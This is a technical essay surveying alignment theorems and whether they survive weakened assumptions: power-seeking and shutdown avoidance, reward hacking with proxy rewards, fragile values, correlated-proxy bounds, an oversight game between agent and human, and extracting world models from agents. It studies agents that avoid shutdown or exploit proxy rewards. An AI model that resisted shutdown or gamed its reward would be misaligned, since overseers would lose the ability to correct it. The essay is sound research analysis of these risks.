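Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that in many environments where an agent can be shut down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. The *orbit* of a reward function is the set of all reward functions produced by permuting its rewards among the states. A tendency holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members favour it as oppose it.

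A simplified version of Pac-Man shows how the count works. The game ends in one of three ways: a ghost kills Pac-Man, he eats a cherry, or he eats an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these endings in six ways. Dying is best in two of these assignments and surviving is best in four, because Pac-Man survives in two of the three endings and either one can be assigned the 10.

This count doesn't justify "almost all" or "stable," because a third of the assignments favour dying and we can't tell from the count alone what happens when a premise is slightly false. Two premises are worth testing.

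The first is optimality. If the endings have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, an agent whose regret is below 5 still has to choose the best ending, so the count still holds. But utilities can be arbitrarily close together, so again no single regret threshold works in every case. A stable version must assume a minimum utility gap between the best ending and the rest.

The theorem also requires the larger set of options to contain an exact copy of the smaller one, with the states relabelled. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness in the environment can make this hard to satisfy, and they leave "almost similar" sets to future work. If the copy is inexact, the proof fails, but the conclusion may still hold. Suppose that whenever Pac-Man heads for a fruit, there is a 1% chance that the ghost catches him. No relabelling turns certain death into a 99% chance of a cherry and a 1% chance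 of death, so the theorem no longer applies. But whenever the cherry is worth more than death, that gamble is also worth more than certain death. Surviving is therefore still best in the same four assignments out of six.

### Retargetable decision-makers

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality. It considers any procedure that takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and chooses between two sets of outcomes, A and B. The procedure is *retargetable* from A to B if some permutation turns every parameter for which it favours A into one for which it favours B. If n permutations do this and no two of them ever produce the same parameter, each parameter that favours A has n partners of its own that favour B. So in every orbit, at least n times as many parameters favour B as favour A.

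This also answered Turner and colleagues' open question of whether more symmetries imply a stronger tendency. In one of their toy environments, they had proved that at least half of each orbit favours avoiding shutdown. An appendix to *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* raises this lower bound to three-quarters.

The weaker premise covers agents that maximize utility, agents that pick an outcome at random, and a simple learning algorithm that tries actions and then repeats the one that seemed best. It excludes agents that always make the same choice, and it also excludes some real training methods. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with rare rewards. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never learns to leave the first room, whatever reward it gets for the items in the game, so nobody can retarget it to the rooms beyond. Turner and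 Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, an algorithm that explores much better, to be highly retargetable. On this view, the premise becomes more nearly true as training methods improve, which is unusual for an idealization and counts in the theorem's favour.

A weaker premise needs its own test against small changes. Turner and Tadepalli expect that, under mild conditions, a procedure shows this tendency after some finite time if it approaches a limit that has the tendency. Those conditions have to exclude near-ties. For example, after t steps of training, an agent might add 1/t to its estimate of the utility of dying and then pick the ending with the highest estimate. For any three different utilities, it eventually picks the best ending. But at every t, some utilities are so close together that it chooses to die under all six permutations. As with optimality, a single training time can work for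 every reward function only if there is a minimum gap between utilities.

### From reward functions to trained agents

Designers do not pick reward functions by shuffling, and a trained agent may pursue something other than its training reward. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to account for both in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that training gives the agent a goal, represented as a reward function, and that the agent's behaviour in training was optimal for it. Many goals usually meet this condition. For example, an agent that always found a coin at the end of a level may have learned to seek either the coin or the end of the level.

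The agent then enters a new situation, from which it cannot reach any state it visited in training. It can shut down, which earns the shutdown state's reward R once, or carry on to other states. Suppose it can move in one step to a state with reward r and stay there forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying is worth 10 times as much as a single visit, so if shutting down is optimal, R must be at least 10r. Now swap the two rewards. The agent's behaviour in training is still optimal, because neither state appeared there, but the agent now avoids shutdown because staying earns 10R and shutting down earns only r.

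If there are n such states to swap with, every goal that favours shutdown has n partners that oppose it. If training picks uniformly at random from the compatible goals, the agent avoids shutdown with probability at least n/(n + 1), which is 90% when n = 9.

The theorem's conclusion survives small departures from the assumption that goals are chosen uniformly. Suppose training makes each goal that favours shutdown up to w times as likely as each one that opposes it. The probability of avoiding shutdown is then at least n/(n + w). For n = 9, raising w from 1 to 1.1 lowers this guarantee only from 90% to about 89%, though at w = 81 it falls to 10%. How large w is in real training is an open question that can't be answered from the theorem.

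Krakovna and Kramar list other idealizations: finitely many states and actions, rewards that are never negative, a high discount factor, and complete separation between the new situation and training. The agent must also choose optimally for whatever goal it has learned. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the result as moving the idealization from optimality to compatibility with training, without removing it.

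### Objections to the power-seeking theorems

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) makes the most detailed case against using these theorems to predict catastrophe. He points out that the argument for catastrophe requires agents that would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The theorem of Turner and colleagues is about avoiding shutdown and keeping options open, and by "power" they mean the ability to achieve a range of goals. An agent could want that kind of power to help people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but they don't prove it.

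Thorstad also objects to how the theorems count states. The single shutdown state can be replaced with "Dreamland," a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave. If eight such states replace Pac-Man's one death, there are ten endings, and the best one is in Dreamland under 80% of the permutations. We should now expect most agents to enter Dreamland and stay, by the same reasoning that led us to expect them to avoid shutdown. If we accept this, designers can easily fix the problem by adding a Dreamland. If we reply that a sensible agent would value all the Dreamland states about equally, we are relying on facts about how agents assign value, which the original count ignored. The verdict therefore changes with the description of the environment, even when nothing that matters to anyone has changed.

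Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about a particular agent by permuting its values. Someone who would help an old lady across the street could instead rob, blackmail or murder her. Most permutations of that person's values favour a crime, and each further crime we think of adds more such permutations, but the person does not become more likely to commit a crime as a result. In terms of the formula n/(n + w), Thorstad's point is that w can grow along with n. An earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), makes the same point about designers, who choose rewards with some care.

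Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this. They say that their result describes what to expect without prior information, that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and that it may be hard to find one that avoids bad incentives. The remaining disagreement is about how well training selects goals, which counting permutations cannot settle. Dreamland is harder to answer because it changes the count.

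The theorems still refute a claim from earlier debates that a machine would resist shutdown only if someone programmed it to preserve itself. In the environments they cover, ordinary reward functions are enough to produce resistance. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) agrees that results with substantial assumptions about goals or environments give only limited support to the general claim that power is useful for most goals. It defends a more general version of that claim, but warns that the claim may be of limited use for prediction. It argues that predictions are more likely to hold where agents have a chance at absolute or nearly absolute power.

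Turner has become one of the critics. In an early online debate, Turner defended studying optimal policies as a necessary first step towards understanding nearly optimal ones. Turner later added a note there conceding that the critic had been right to call the focus on optimal policies misguided and that ignoring the point had been a serious error. Turner still thinks the theorems have interesting implications for agents that plan with an internal utility function, but not for the optimal policies for a reward function.

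## Checking whether an impossibility result survives a weaker demand

No ratio of whole numbers has a square of exactly 2, but the square of 1.4142 is within 0.00004 of 2, and other ratios come as close as anyone likes. Someone who would accept an approximate answer can therefore ignore this impossibility. They can't ignore the impossibility of finding a whole number whose square is 2, because the square of every whole number is at least 1 away from 2.

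Impossibility theorems in alignment often rule out something perfect, such as a proxy reward that never misranks two policies. A theorist can check whether near-perfection is also impossible by weakening the requirement slightly and trying to prove the theorem again. If the proof relies on one bad case, the theorist can also perturb that case to see whether it stays bad, and estimate how likely such cases are. Some impossibility results in voting theory survive these checks, but a worst case in linear programming does not.

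### Voting rules with rare paradoxes

Kenneth Arrow's theorem is about rules that combine voters' rankings of three or more alternatives into a group ranking. The group ranking must be transitive, so if it puts A above B and B above C, it also puts A above C. The group's order of A and B must depend only on how each voter orders those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. If all voters put A above B, the group ranking must too. Only a dictatorship, which copies one voter's ranking, meets all these conditions.

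Suppose we allow the group ranking to go in a circle occasionally, and each of n voters picks one of the six rankings of three alternatives at random. Arrow's theorem then implies only that a non-dictatorial rule meeting the other conditions fails on at least one combination of ballots, so its probability of failing is at least 6⁻ⁿ. For 20 voters, that is about 1 in 3.7 quadrillion. Mossel (2009), in *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem*, points out that one could therefore argue that the theorem does not hold in practice.

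Allowing a voting rule to produce an occasional circle does not avoid Arrow's impossibility result. Gil Kalai took the first step toward proving this in 2002, for balanced rules, which rank each pair of alternatives either way equally often. If such a rule produces a circle with probability below ε, it differs from some dictatorship on at most a constant times ε of all ballot combinations. Kalai also showed, in *A Fourier-theoretic perspective on the Condorcet paradox and Arrow's theorem*, that when a balanced rule gives all voters equivalent roles, the probability of a consistent ranking is at most 0.9192 as the number of voters grows, so at least 8% of elections end in a circle.

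Mossel removed the balance assumption. For every ε there is a δ, the same for any number of voters, such that any rule with independence and a paradox probability below δ is within ε of one with independence that never produces a paradox. With three alternatives, these paradox-free rules are all undesirable: dictatorships, rules that reverse one voter's ranking, and rules that always put the same alternative first or always put it last.

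Mossel's δ was exp(−C/ε²¹), which for ε = 0.1 has an exponent of −C × 10²¹. Keller's *A Tight Quantitative Version of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (2010) raised δ to Cε³ and showed that any further improvement is at most logarithmic. Relaxing independence doesn't avoid the impossibility either. According to *Complete Characterization of Functions Satisfying the Conditions of Arrow's Theorem* (2009), a transitive rule that satisfies independence on most ballot combinations agrees with a dictatorship on most of them.

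The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that if a voting rule picks a single winner, lets at least three alternatives win, and is not a dictatorship, some voter can sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking. Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, asked whether such opportunities could be negligibly rare. They proved that if a rule for n voters chooses among three alternatives, treats them alike, and differs from every dictatorship on at least a fraction ε of ballot combinations, a random false ballot from a random voter succeeds with probability at least a constant times ε²/n. For fixed ε, this probability may shrink as the number of voters grows, but no faster than in proportion to 1/n.

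Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, extended this to four or more alternatives. *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (2011) dropped the requirement that the voting rule treat alternatives alike, and its explicit bound for n voters and k alternatives is ε¹⁵/(10³⁹n⁶⁷k¹⁶⁶). With three alternatives and ε = 0.1, this is stronger than the trivial bound of 6⁻ⁿ only above roughly 400 voters, where both are around 10⁻³⁰⁷. So the impossibility survives the weaker demand in principle, but the bound is too small on its own to give anyone running an election reason to worry.

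All these results also assume a distribution of votes, usually the uniform one. Friedgut and colleagues note that no such theorem can hold for every distribution, since voters might cast only combinations of ballots that nobody can manipulate.

### A worst case that noise removes

Linear programming means maximizing a quantity, such as profit, subject to linear limits, for example on materials and labour. The allowed choices form a many-sided solid, and the simplex method moves from corner to corner, improving the result as it goes. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty built a distorted n-dimensional cube on which a standard version of the method visits all 2ⁿ corners, which takes more than a quadrillion steps when n = 50. The method is still fast on most practical problems.

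Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained the discrepancy in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms* (2004). They let an adversary choose any problem, then added a little random noise to its numbers and averaged the running time over the noise. For one version of the simplex method, they proved that whatever problem the adversary chooses, this average grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and with 1/σ, where σ is the size of the noise. Klee and Minty's theorem remains true, but its hard problems are too rare near any given problem to matter when the data contain random errors.

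How much a bad case raises the average running time depends on both how rare it is and how slow it is. Suppose a program takes one second, except on an interval of inputs of width w, where it takes T seconds. If the noise spreads the input evenly over a width s, the average time is at most about 1 + Tw/s. With w = 10⁻⁹ and s = 0.001, a bad case of a million seconds adds at most about one second to the average, but one of a billion seconds can add about a thousand.

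### Proxy rewards that never misrank policies

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy reward and a true reward *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. It proves that when policies can randomize freely, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one rates all policies the same.

Suppose an agent chooses once among three actions with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the proxy gives 1, 0.51 and 0. Both rewards rank the actions in the same order. But a gamble that takes the first action with probability 0.505 and the third otherwise is worth 0.505 under both rewards, so it is better than the second action by 0.005 under the true reward and worse by 0.005 under the proxy. For any error in the proxy's value for the second action, however small, there is a gamble between the first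 and third actions that the two rewards rank differently against the second.

One way to weaken the demand is to consider fewer policies. Skalse and colleagues showed that keeping only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, because both sets still contain small neighbourhoods of randomized policies. It does help to keep only a finite list, such as three policies that each take a different action. A proxy that assigns those actions rewards of 1, 0 and 0 ignores the difference between the second and third but never reverses the order of any two.

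Skalse and colleagues stated this for every finite list with at least two policies that behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the condition, needed for their proof, that the policies' discounted visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) do not all lie on one line. A list of only two policies always violates this condition. If two rewards each prefer one of the two policies, they rank the pair either the same way or in opposite orders.

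The other way to weaken the demand is to ignore small reversals, which Skalse and colleagues suggest for future work. If the two rewards differ by at most e at each step, each policy's two returns differ by at most e/(1 − γ), so when the proxy reverses the order of two policies, their true returns differ by at most 2e/(1 − γ). For the three actions above, this bound is 0.02. The theorem therefore rules out perfect agreement, but not a proxy that makes only negligible mistakes, provided its worst-case error is small.

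*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* works this out for errors in an agent's model of its environment. Exact agreement on the ranking of policies is again impossible on large policy sets, except in trivial or equivalent cases. Now count a reversal only if the true environment and the model each favour their own choice by more than ε. With rewards between 0 and 1, and a total variation distance of at most δ between the true and modelled next-state probabilities, no such reversal occurs as long as

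1/(1 − γ) ≤ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2,

and no better bound is possible. Take ε to be a tenth of the largest possible return. For γ = 0.9, the model may then be wrong by up to 0.012, but for γ = 0.99 only by 0.0011. The guarantee exists at every horizon, but the required accuracy rises quickly.

### Fragile values

These guarantees limit the size of the largest error. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when training limits only how often errors occur. In its finite model, people and an agent each give every state of the world a value from 0 to 1, and these values differ on at most a fraction β of states. The agent's values are *catastrophic* if optimizing the world with ever greater power drives the expected human value to its minimum, whichever optimization method the agent uses.

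Suppose people do not value all states equally and rate no state a perfect 1. Then catastrophic values can pass the test exactly when β is at least 1/N, where N is the number of states. If β is smaller, the agent can't be wrong about any state. When β equals 1/N, the agent can value the worst state at 1 and still be right about all the others.

Cross and colleagues illustrate this with two trains approaching a junction with two switches:

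| Switch settings | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

The agent is wrong about one state in four and causes a crash. With 20 switches there are over a million settings, so a test would have to rule out an error rate of one in a million.

Unlike Klee and Minty's bad case, this one persists under noise. If we change each of the agent's values by less than 0.05, the crash still ranks highest.

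A small change in the human values can make the threshold jump. Cross and colleagues prove that when people use at least three different values and rate m states as perfect, the threshold rises to (m + 1)/N, because a catastrophic agent must also undervalue every perfect state. Raising the first row's human value from 0.9 to 1 therefore doubles the threshold from 1/4 to 1/2. But an agent that matches people on the first three rows and still gives the crash a 1 is now indifferent between the best state and the worst. If it picks each half the time, the expected human value is 0.5, so the agent no longer counts as catastrophic even though half the value is lost. Lowering the perfect state's value by any amount restores the old threshold, so the higher threshold holds only when people rate some state as exactly perfect.

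To estimate how likely such agents are, suppose there are 1,000 states, the best has a human value of 0.9, and the agent is wrong about ten random states, giving each a random value between 0 and 1. The chance that at least one of these wrong values exceeds 0.9 is about 65%, and with 100 errors it is almost certain. The agent then picks a state that is effectively random. This will rarely be the very worst state, which the theorem's definition requires, but it will often be far from the best. Random noise helps the simplex method because nothing is searching for the bad cases, whereas an optimizer selects overvalued states.

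Cross and colleagues also prove a continuous version, where states are points in a cube and values vary continuously from 0 to 1. Training guarantees that the two sets of values differ by more than α on less than a fraction β of sampled states. Catastrophic values can meet this guarantee however small α and β are. The proof adds a spike at the state people value least and makes it narrow enough for the sampling to miss.

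A limit on steepness would exclude very thin spikes. Suppose the world is one-dimensional, the human value is f(x) = x, and the agent's values have a Lipschitz constant of at most 10. A spike that reaches 1 at x = 0 must then exceed the human value by more than 0.1 on at least 8% of the interval, so a test with α = 0.1 and β = 0.08 would catch it. In ten dimensions, the same argument guarantees such an error on only about one part in 10¹¹ of the cube. The limit still removes the impossibility there, but no practical test would find the spike by random sampling.

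In the third model, the agent cares about everything people care about but may trade those things off differently. A restaurant agent that values both meals served and customer satisfaction can still sacrifice satisfaction completely. The theorem does not limit how wrong the trade-offs can be. If the worst-case error in the agent's overall valuation is small, regret is still guaranteed to be low, so this result does not show that nearly correct trade-offs are dangerous.

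Cross and colleagues say that their proof shows existence but not likelihood, and that the spike it uses is not a natural set of values. Estimating the likelihood would require a probability distribution over the values that training produces. They recommend considering designs that optimize less, such as the quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction q of states. If the agent is wrong about a fraction β of states, a quantilizer picks one of them with probability at most β/q. With β = 1% and q = 10%, that probability is at most 10%, but the quantilizer usually picks a state that is worse than the best one.

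### A positive bound for correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn limited optimization into a guarantee. They start from a *base policy*, such as typical human behaviour, and require the proxy and true rewards to have a positive correlation r on the states and actions that this policy produces. For any new policy,

true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

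Both gains are relative to the base policy, and each σ is the standard deviation of a reward under that policy. To get χ², we take the ratio of how often the new policy visits each state and action to how often the base policy does, average it under the new policy, and subtract 1. It is infinite if the new policy does something the base policy never does.

In the railway example, if the base policy chooses all four settings equally often, the correlation is −0.13, and the agent's values fail the requirement. If the base policy instead causes a crash only 1% of the time and chooses each other setting 33% of the time, the correlation is 0.89, although the agent still rates the crash highest. For a policy that always crashes, χ² is 99, and the bound permits a loss of 0.71, which is vacuous because the loss can't exceed 0.66. For a policy that always sends both trains straight, χ² is about 2,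 and the bound guarantees a gain of at least 0.11, while the real gain is 0.24. An agent that maximizes the bound instead of the proxy alone would therefore avoid the crash.

The bound doesn't guarantee that a better policy exists or that training will find one. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that in tasks with many steps, limiting how much the action probabilities change in each state is generally not enough, because small changes can lead to very different states. The usual Kullback–Leibler penalty grows more slowly on rare behaviour, and it can fail when reward errors are heavy-tailed.

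Experiments tested the approach in five settings, including traffic control, insulin dosing and language-model training. Optimizing the proxy without a penalty always gave a lower true reward than the base policy. With a χ² penalty, the true reward rose above the base policy's in all five. However, these results use the best penalty strength for each setting, and a designer who can't measure the true reward would have to choose the strength some other way.

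### Does impossibility at zero error carry over?

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) claims that if a theorem shows that perfectly safe policies have measure zero (no volume) among all settings of a model's parameters, then under certain conditions the policies with error at most ε also have measure zero, for every ε > 0. If this were right, nobody would need to check each such theorem separately to see whether it still holds when some error is allowed.

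A single parameter θ between −1 and 1, with error |θ|, gives a counterexample. Only θ = 0 is perfectly safe, and a single point has length zero. But the settings with error at most 0.01 form an interval of length 0.02. More generally, suppose a perfectly safe setting exists away from the edge of the parameter space. Yao assumes that the error changes continuously with the parameters, so all settings close enough to the safe one have error below ε, and together they have positive volume.

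The proof reverses an inclusion. It picks a tolerance δ stricter than ε and treats the policies that meet ε as a subset of those that meet δ, but the looser tolerance admits more policies. It also relies on a lemma missing from the paper to show that a suitable δ exists. One of Yao's conditions is that the original argument never uses the fact that the error is zero. Such an argument would already cover positive errors, so the shortcut would add nothing.

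Yao's own experiment also conflicts with the claim. Of 50,000 randomly sampled linear policies, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 0.01. If such policies formed a set of measure zero, random sampling from a continuous distribution would almost surely have found none. Safe policies may still be very rare. For example, if safety requires each of ten parameters to be within 0.01 of zero, only one setting in 10²⁰ qualifies. But training does not choose parameters uniformly at random.

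A separate theorem in the same paper allows a positive but tiny error. Yao proves that checking a policy on all 2ᵐ possible inputs of m bits is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and that this remains true for any error tolerance below 2⁻ᵐ. But a policy that fails on even one input has an error rate of at least 2⁻ᵐ, so a tolerance below that permits no failures. If we accept an error rate of up to 1% on random inputs, 299 tests without a failure rule out any higher rate with 95% confidence. For a rate of one in a billion, which Yao considers necessary for high-stakes systems, it takes about three billion tests. Yao replies that a capable system will seek out the rare inputs where it fails, so an average over random inputs is the wrong measure. That may be true, but the argument then needs a theorem about worst-case inputs with a tolerance that permits some failures.

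## Deriving bounds for nearly optimal agents

When a conclusion survives small departures from the assumptions, the theorist has to work out how quickly it weakens as those departures grow. For agents that act over many steps, most of the formulas come from two short calculations, one for errors in rewards and one for errors in transition probabilities.

### Errors in rewards and transitions

As with proxy rewards, a reward error of at most κ per step changes any policy's return by at most κ + γκ + γ²κ + … = κ/(1 − γ), and the difference between two policies' returns by at most twice that. So if an agent is within ε of optimal for a learned reward, its regret under the true reward is at most ε + 2κ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a reward error of 0.01 per step can increase the regret by as much as 2.

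Errors in transition probabilities can do more damage, since one wrong step can put the agent somewhere else for all later steps. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model's next-state probabilities are always within a total variation distance of δ of the true ones. Run the same policy in the real environment and in the model. We can pair the two runs so that they separate with probability at most δ at each step. By step t they have separated with probability at most tδ, and from then on their rewards can differ by up to 1 per step. The two returns therefore differ by at most

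δ(γ + 2γ² + 3γ³ + …) = γδ/(1 − γ)².

This result is the *simulation lemma*. An agent with discount factor γ has an effective horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps, so the effect of a reward error grows in proportion to this horizon, and the effect of a transition error grows with its square.

The exact probability of having separated by step t is at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᵗ, and using it instead of tδ gives a sharper bound, γδ/[(1 − γ)(1 − γ + γδ)]. For γ = 0.99, where no return can exceed 100, the two compare as follows:

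| Transition error δ | Simple bound | Sharper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 91 |

No formula that uses only δ and γ can improve on the sharper bound, because one example attains it exactly. In that example, a machine earns 1 per step until it breaks. It breaks with probability δ at each step, but in the model it runs forever.

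If an agent plans in such a model with a learned reward, and its plan comes within ε of the best plan in that model, its true regret is at most ε + 2κ/(1 − γ) + 2γδ/(1 − γ)². More data usually shrinks δ, but not to zero if the learner's class of models leaves out the true environment.

### Copying a demonstrator

The same squared growth can occur when an agent learns by copying a person. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the agent disagrees with the person on a fraction e of steps in the situations the person visits. The agent makes at least one mistake with probability at most Te. After a mistake, it may be in situations that no demonstration covered, and it can incur an extra cost of up to 1 at every remaining step. Its expected total cost therefore exceeds the person's by at most T²e, a bound that Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in *Efficient Reductions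 for Imitation Learning* (2010).

This growth can actually occur, for example in a walk along a narrow ledge. Suppose the copy falls off with probability e at each step, and loses 1 for that step and every later one. Over 100 steps with e = 0.001, the expected loss is about 4.9, compared with a bound of 10. With e = 0.01, the expected loss is about 37, and the bound of 100 is vacuous because the loss can't exceed 100 anyway.

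Later work improves on the squared bound by measuring error differently. By the *performance difference lemma*, the copy's total extra cost equals the sum, over the steps it takes, of the extra cost each action would cause if the demonstrator took over immediately afterwards. The proof replaces the demonstrator's actions with the copy's one step at a time and adds up the changes. If each mistake would add at most u to the cost with the demonstrator taking over right after it, and the copy errs in a fraction e of the situations it reaches itself, the total extra cost is at most uTe. For u = 2, T = 100 and e = 0.01, this bound is 2.

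In 2011, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell designed the DAgger algorithm to make this second kind of error small. It runs the current copy, records what the demonstrator would have done in the situations the copy reached, adds these answers to the training data and retrains. It can't help much on the ledge, where a fall can add up to T to the total loss even if the demonstrator takes over.

Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that copying a demonstrator without asking it further questions can also avoid a loss bound that grows with T². If the copy departs from a deterministic demonstrator anywhere in an episode with probability q, it loses at most qT. The extra factor of T appears only when we estimate q as Te, where e is the error per step. They instead bound q directly by training the copy to maximize the probability of whole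 demonstrations. For a finite class of policies that contains the demonstrator's, their bound on q is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations and has no factor of T.

### The Oversight Game

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, use the reward calculation to relax an alignment theorem. At each step, an AI agent either acts on its own or asks, and a person simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee it. The person can change the action only if the agent asks. If both have the same reward function and the agent can stop asking in some state without lowering its own value, then stopping can't lower the person's value either.

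Now suppose each player's reward is a shared part plus a private part of size at most κ.

1. For any pair of policies, each player's value is within κ/(1 − γ) of the return from the shared part.
2. The agent's change of policy does not lower its own value, so it lowers the shared return by at most 2κ/(1 − γ).
3. Going from the shared return to the person's value can lose another 2κ/(1 − γ), so the person loses at most 4κ/(1 − γ).

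The proof does not depend on the agent changing from asking to acting, so the bound holds for any policy change that does not leave the agent worse off.

In one of Overman and Bayati's experiments, an agent crosses a grid that contains lava. The discount factor is 0.99, the penalties for asking and overseeing are 0.1 each, and the penalty for entering lava is 50. Suppose that only the agent incurs the penalty for asking and only the person incurs the penalty for overseeing. If we leave both penalties out of the shared part, κ is 0.1 and the bound is 40. If we use the average of the two rewards as the shared part, κ is 0.05 and the bound drops to 20. A loss of 20 is still as bad for the person as a 40% chance of entering lava immediately. To limit the loss to the equivalent of a 1% chance, κ would have to be at most 0.00125. They also trained players with unequal penalties, and those players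 still learned to avoid lava completely, so the real loss can be far below the worst case.

Another of their theorems, with the same costs and discount factor, guarantees complete safety if the penalty for a violation is larger than 20/η, where every unsafe policy causes a violation with probability at least η. In this grid no positive η exists, because a policy that randomizes can enter lava as rarely as anyone likes. A weaker bound still holds if some policy is completely safe. That policy's asking and overseeing cost at most 20 in total, so a policy that maximizes the shared reward can lose at most 20 to violations. Leaving aside a small charge per step, its discounted probability of a violation is therefore at most 20/50 = 40% with a penalty of 50, and at most 1% with a penalty of 2,000.

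### Nearly optimal value, different behaviour

An agent can have almost no regret and still never do what an optimal agent would. In the earlier example with rewards of 1 and 1 − g, an agent with a regret of ε can choose the worse action with probability up to ε/g, or always if ε is at least g.

The performance difference lemma extends this to many steps. With an optimal policy as the reference, regret is the discounted sum of what each action loses compared with the best one available. If every suboptimal action loses at least g, the expected discounted number of suboptimal actions is at most ε/g. For ε = 0.001, this bound is 0.002 when g is 0.5, but 1 when g is 0.001. Any conclusion about behaviour therefore needs a lower limit on g, or some way to use actions that are nearly as good as the best one.

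### Reading a world model off an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) show in *General agents contain world models* that anyone who can watch a sufficiently capable agent choose between goals can recover its environment's transition probabilities from the points where the agent is nearly indifferent.

The environment must have finitely many states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that never change. Every state must be reachable from every other, and the agent must see the current state. The agent's policy must be deterministic and can depend on the goal and the history so far. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher at the next step", or a choice among several sequences. Its *depth* is the length of its longest sequence. The agent must achieve every goal of depth up to n with probability at least (1 −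 δ) times the highest achievable probability, where δ is its failure rate.

To estimate the probability p that action a in state s leads to state s′, we give the agent an either-or goal. It must try the action m times, returning to s between attempts, and it wins in one of two ways:

- It starts by taking action a, and s′ then follows at most k of the m attempts.
- It starts by taking some other action b, and s′ then follows more than k of them.

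The agent can always get back to s, so its best chance of winning each way is the chance of getting the required number of successes in m independent trials. Its first action shows which way it is trying to win. The first way is certain to succeed when k = m, and the second is more likely to succeed when k is far below mp. As k rises from 0, an optimal agent switches from the second way to the first near the median number of successes, which is within 1 of mp. We can therefore estimate p as k*/m, where k* is the smallest k at which the agent chooses the first way.

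An agent with a failure rate of δ may switch too early or too late, but only where the two bets are close. Both "at most k* successes" and "at least k* successes" must have probability at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). By Chebyshev's one-sided inequality, k* is then at most √(mp(1 − p)/(1 − δ)) away from mp. Since m attempts need a goal of depth n = 2m + 1, the error in the estimate is at most

√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

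For p = 0.5, n = 50 and δ = 0.04, this is about 0.10. For p = 0.01 it is about 0.02, which is twice the value we are trying to estimate. Getting within 10% of the true value requires a depth of about 210 when p = 0.5 and about 20,600 when p = 0.01.

The formula's bound is looser than necessary for common events. Depth 50 allows 24 attempts, and calculating the binomial probabilities directly shows that an estimate of 0.5 puts the true value between about 0.477 and 0.523. The error is a real problem for rare events, because at this depth every transition with a probability below about 2.8% gets an estimate of 0. An agent can therefore meet the premises without distinguishing an action that causes a disaster 1% of the time from one that never does. Richens and colleagues note that agents with a limited depth or a positive failure rate need not learn such transitions.

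A high failure rate is less of an obstacle. At δ = 0.9, goals ten times as deep give about the same accuracy as an optimal agent would at the original depth. But the failure rate must stay within δ for every goal the method uses, not just on average. The rate is also relative to the best achievable probability of success. If an agent picks a plan that works once in a billion tries over one that works once in a million, its failure rate on that goal is 99.9%, although the difference hardly affects its chance of success. The either-or goals in the proof avoid this problem because one of the two bets always has at least a 50% chance.

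### Myopic agents and agents that break the premises

At depth 1 the formula divides by zero. Richens and colleagues therefore treated agents that care only about the next step separately, and proved that even an optimal one need not reveal anything about a transition probability. If button A opens a door more often than button B, an optimal agent trying to open the door will choose A. We can infer from this choice that A is better, but not how often either button works. If all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal, so the agent's choices are compatible with any value of the transition probability p from 0 to 1.

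An experiment tested the extraction method on agents that violate the theorem's assumption about failure rates. The environment had 20 states and 5 actions, with at most 5 possible outcomes for each action in each state. Agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount of data. The test used simpler either-or goals than the proof, each satisfied by either a run of successes or a run of failures. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so its worst-case δ was 1 and the theorem gave no bound.

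The method still worked. At depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for those with 10,000. The average error also shrank roughly as 1/√n, where n is the greatest depth at which an agent kept its average failure rate to 0.04. The theorem's formula requires the worst-case failure rate, so we can't use this average in it.

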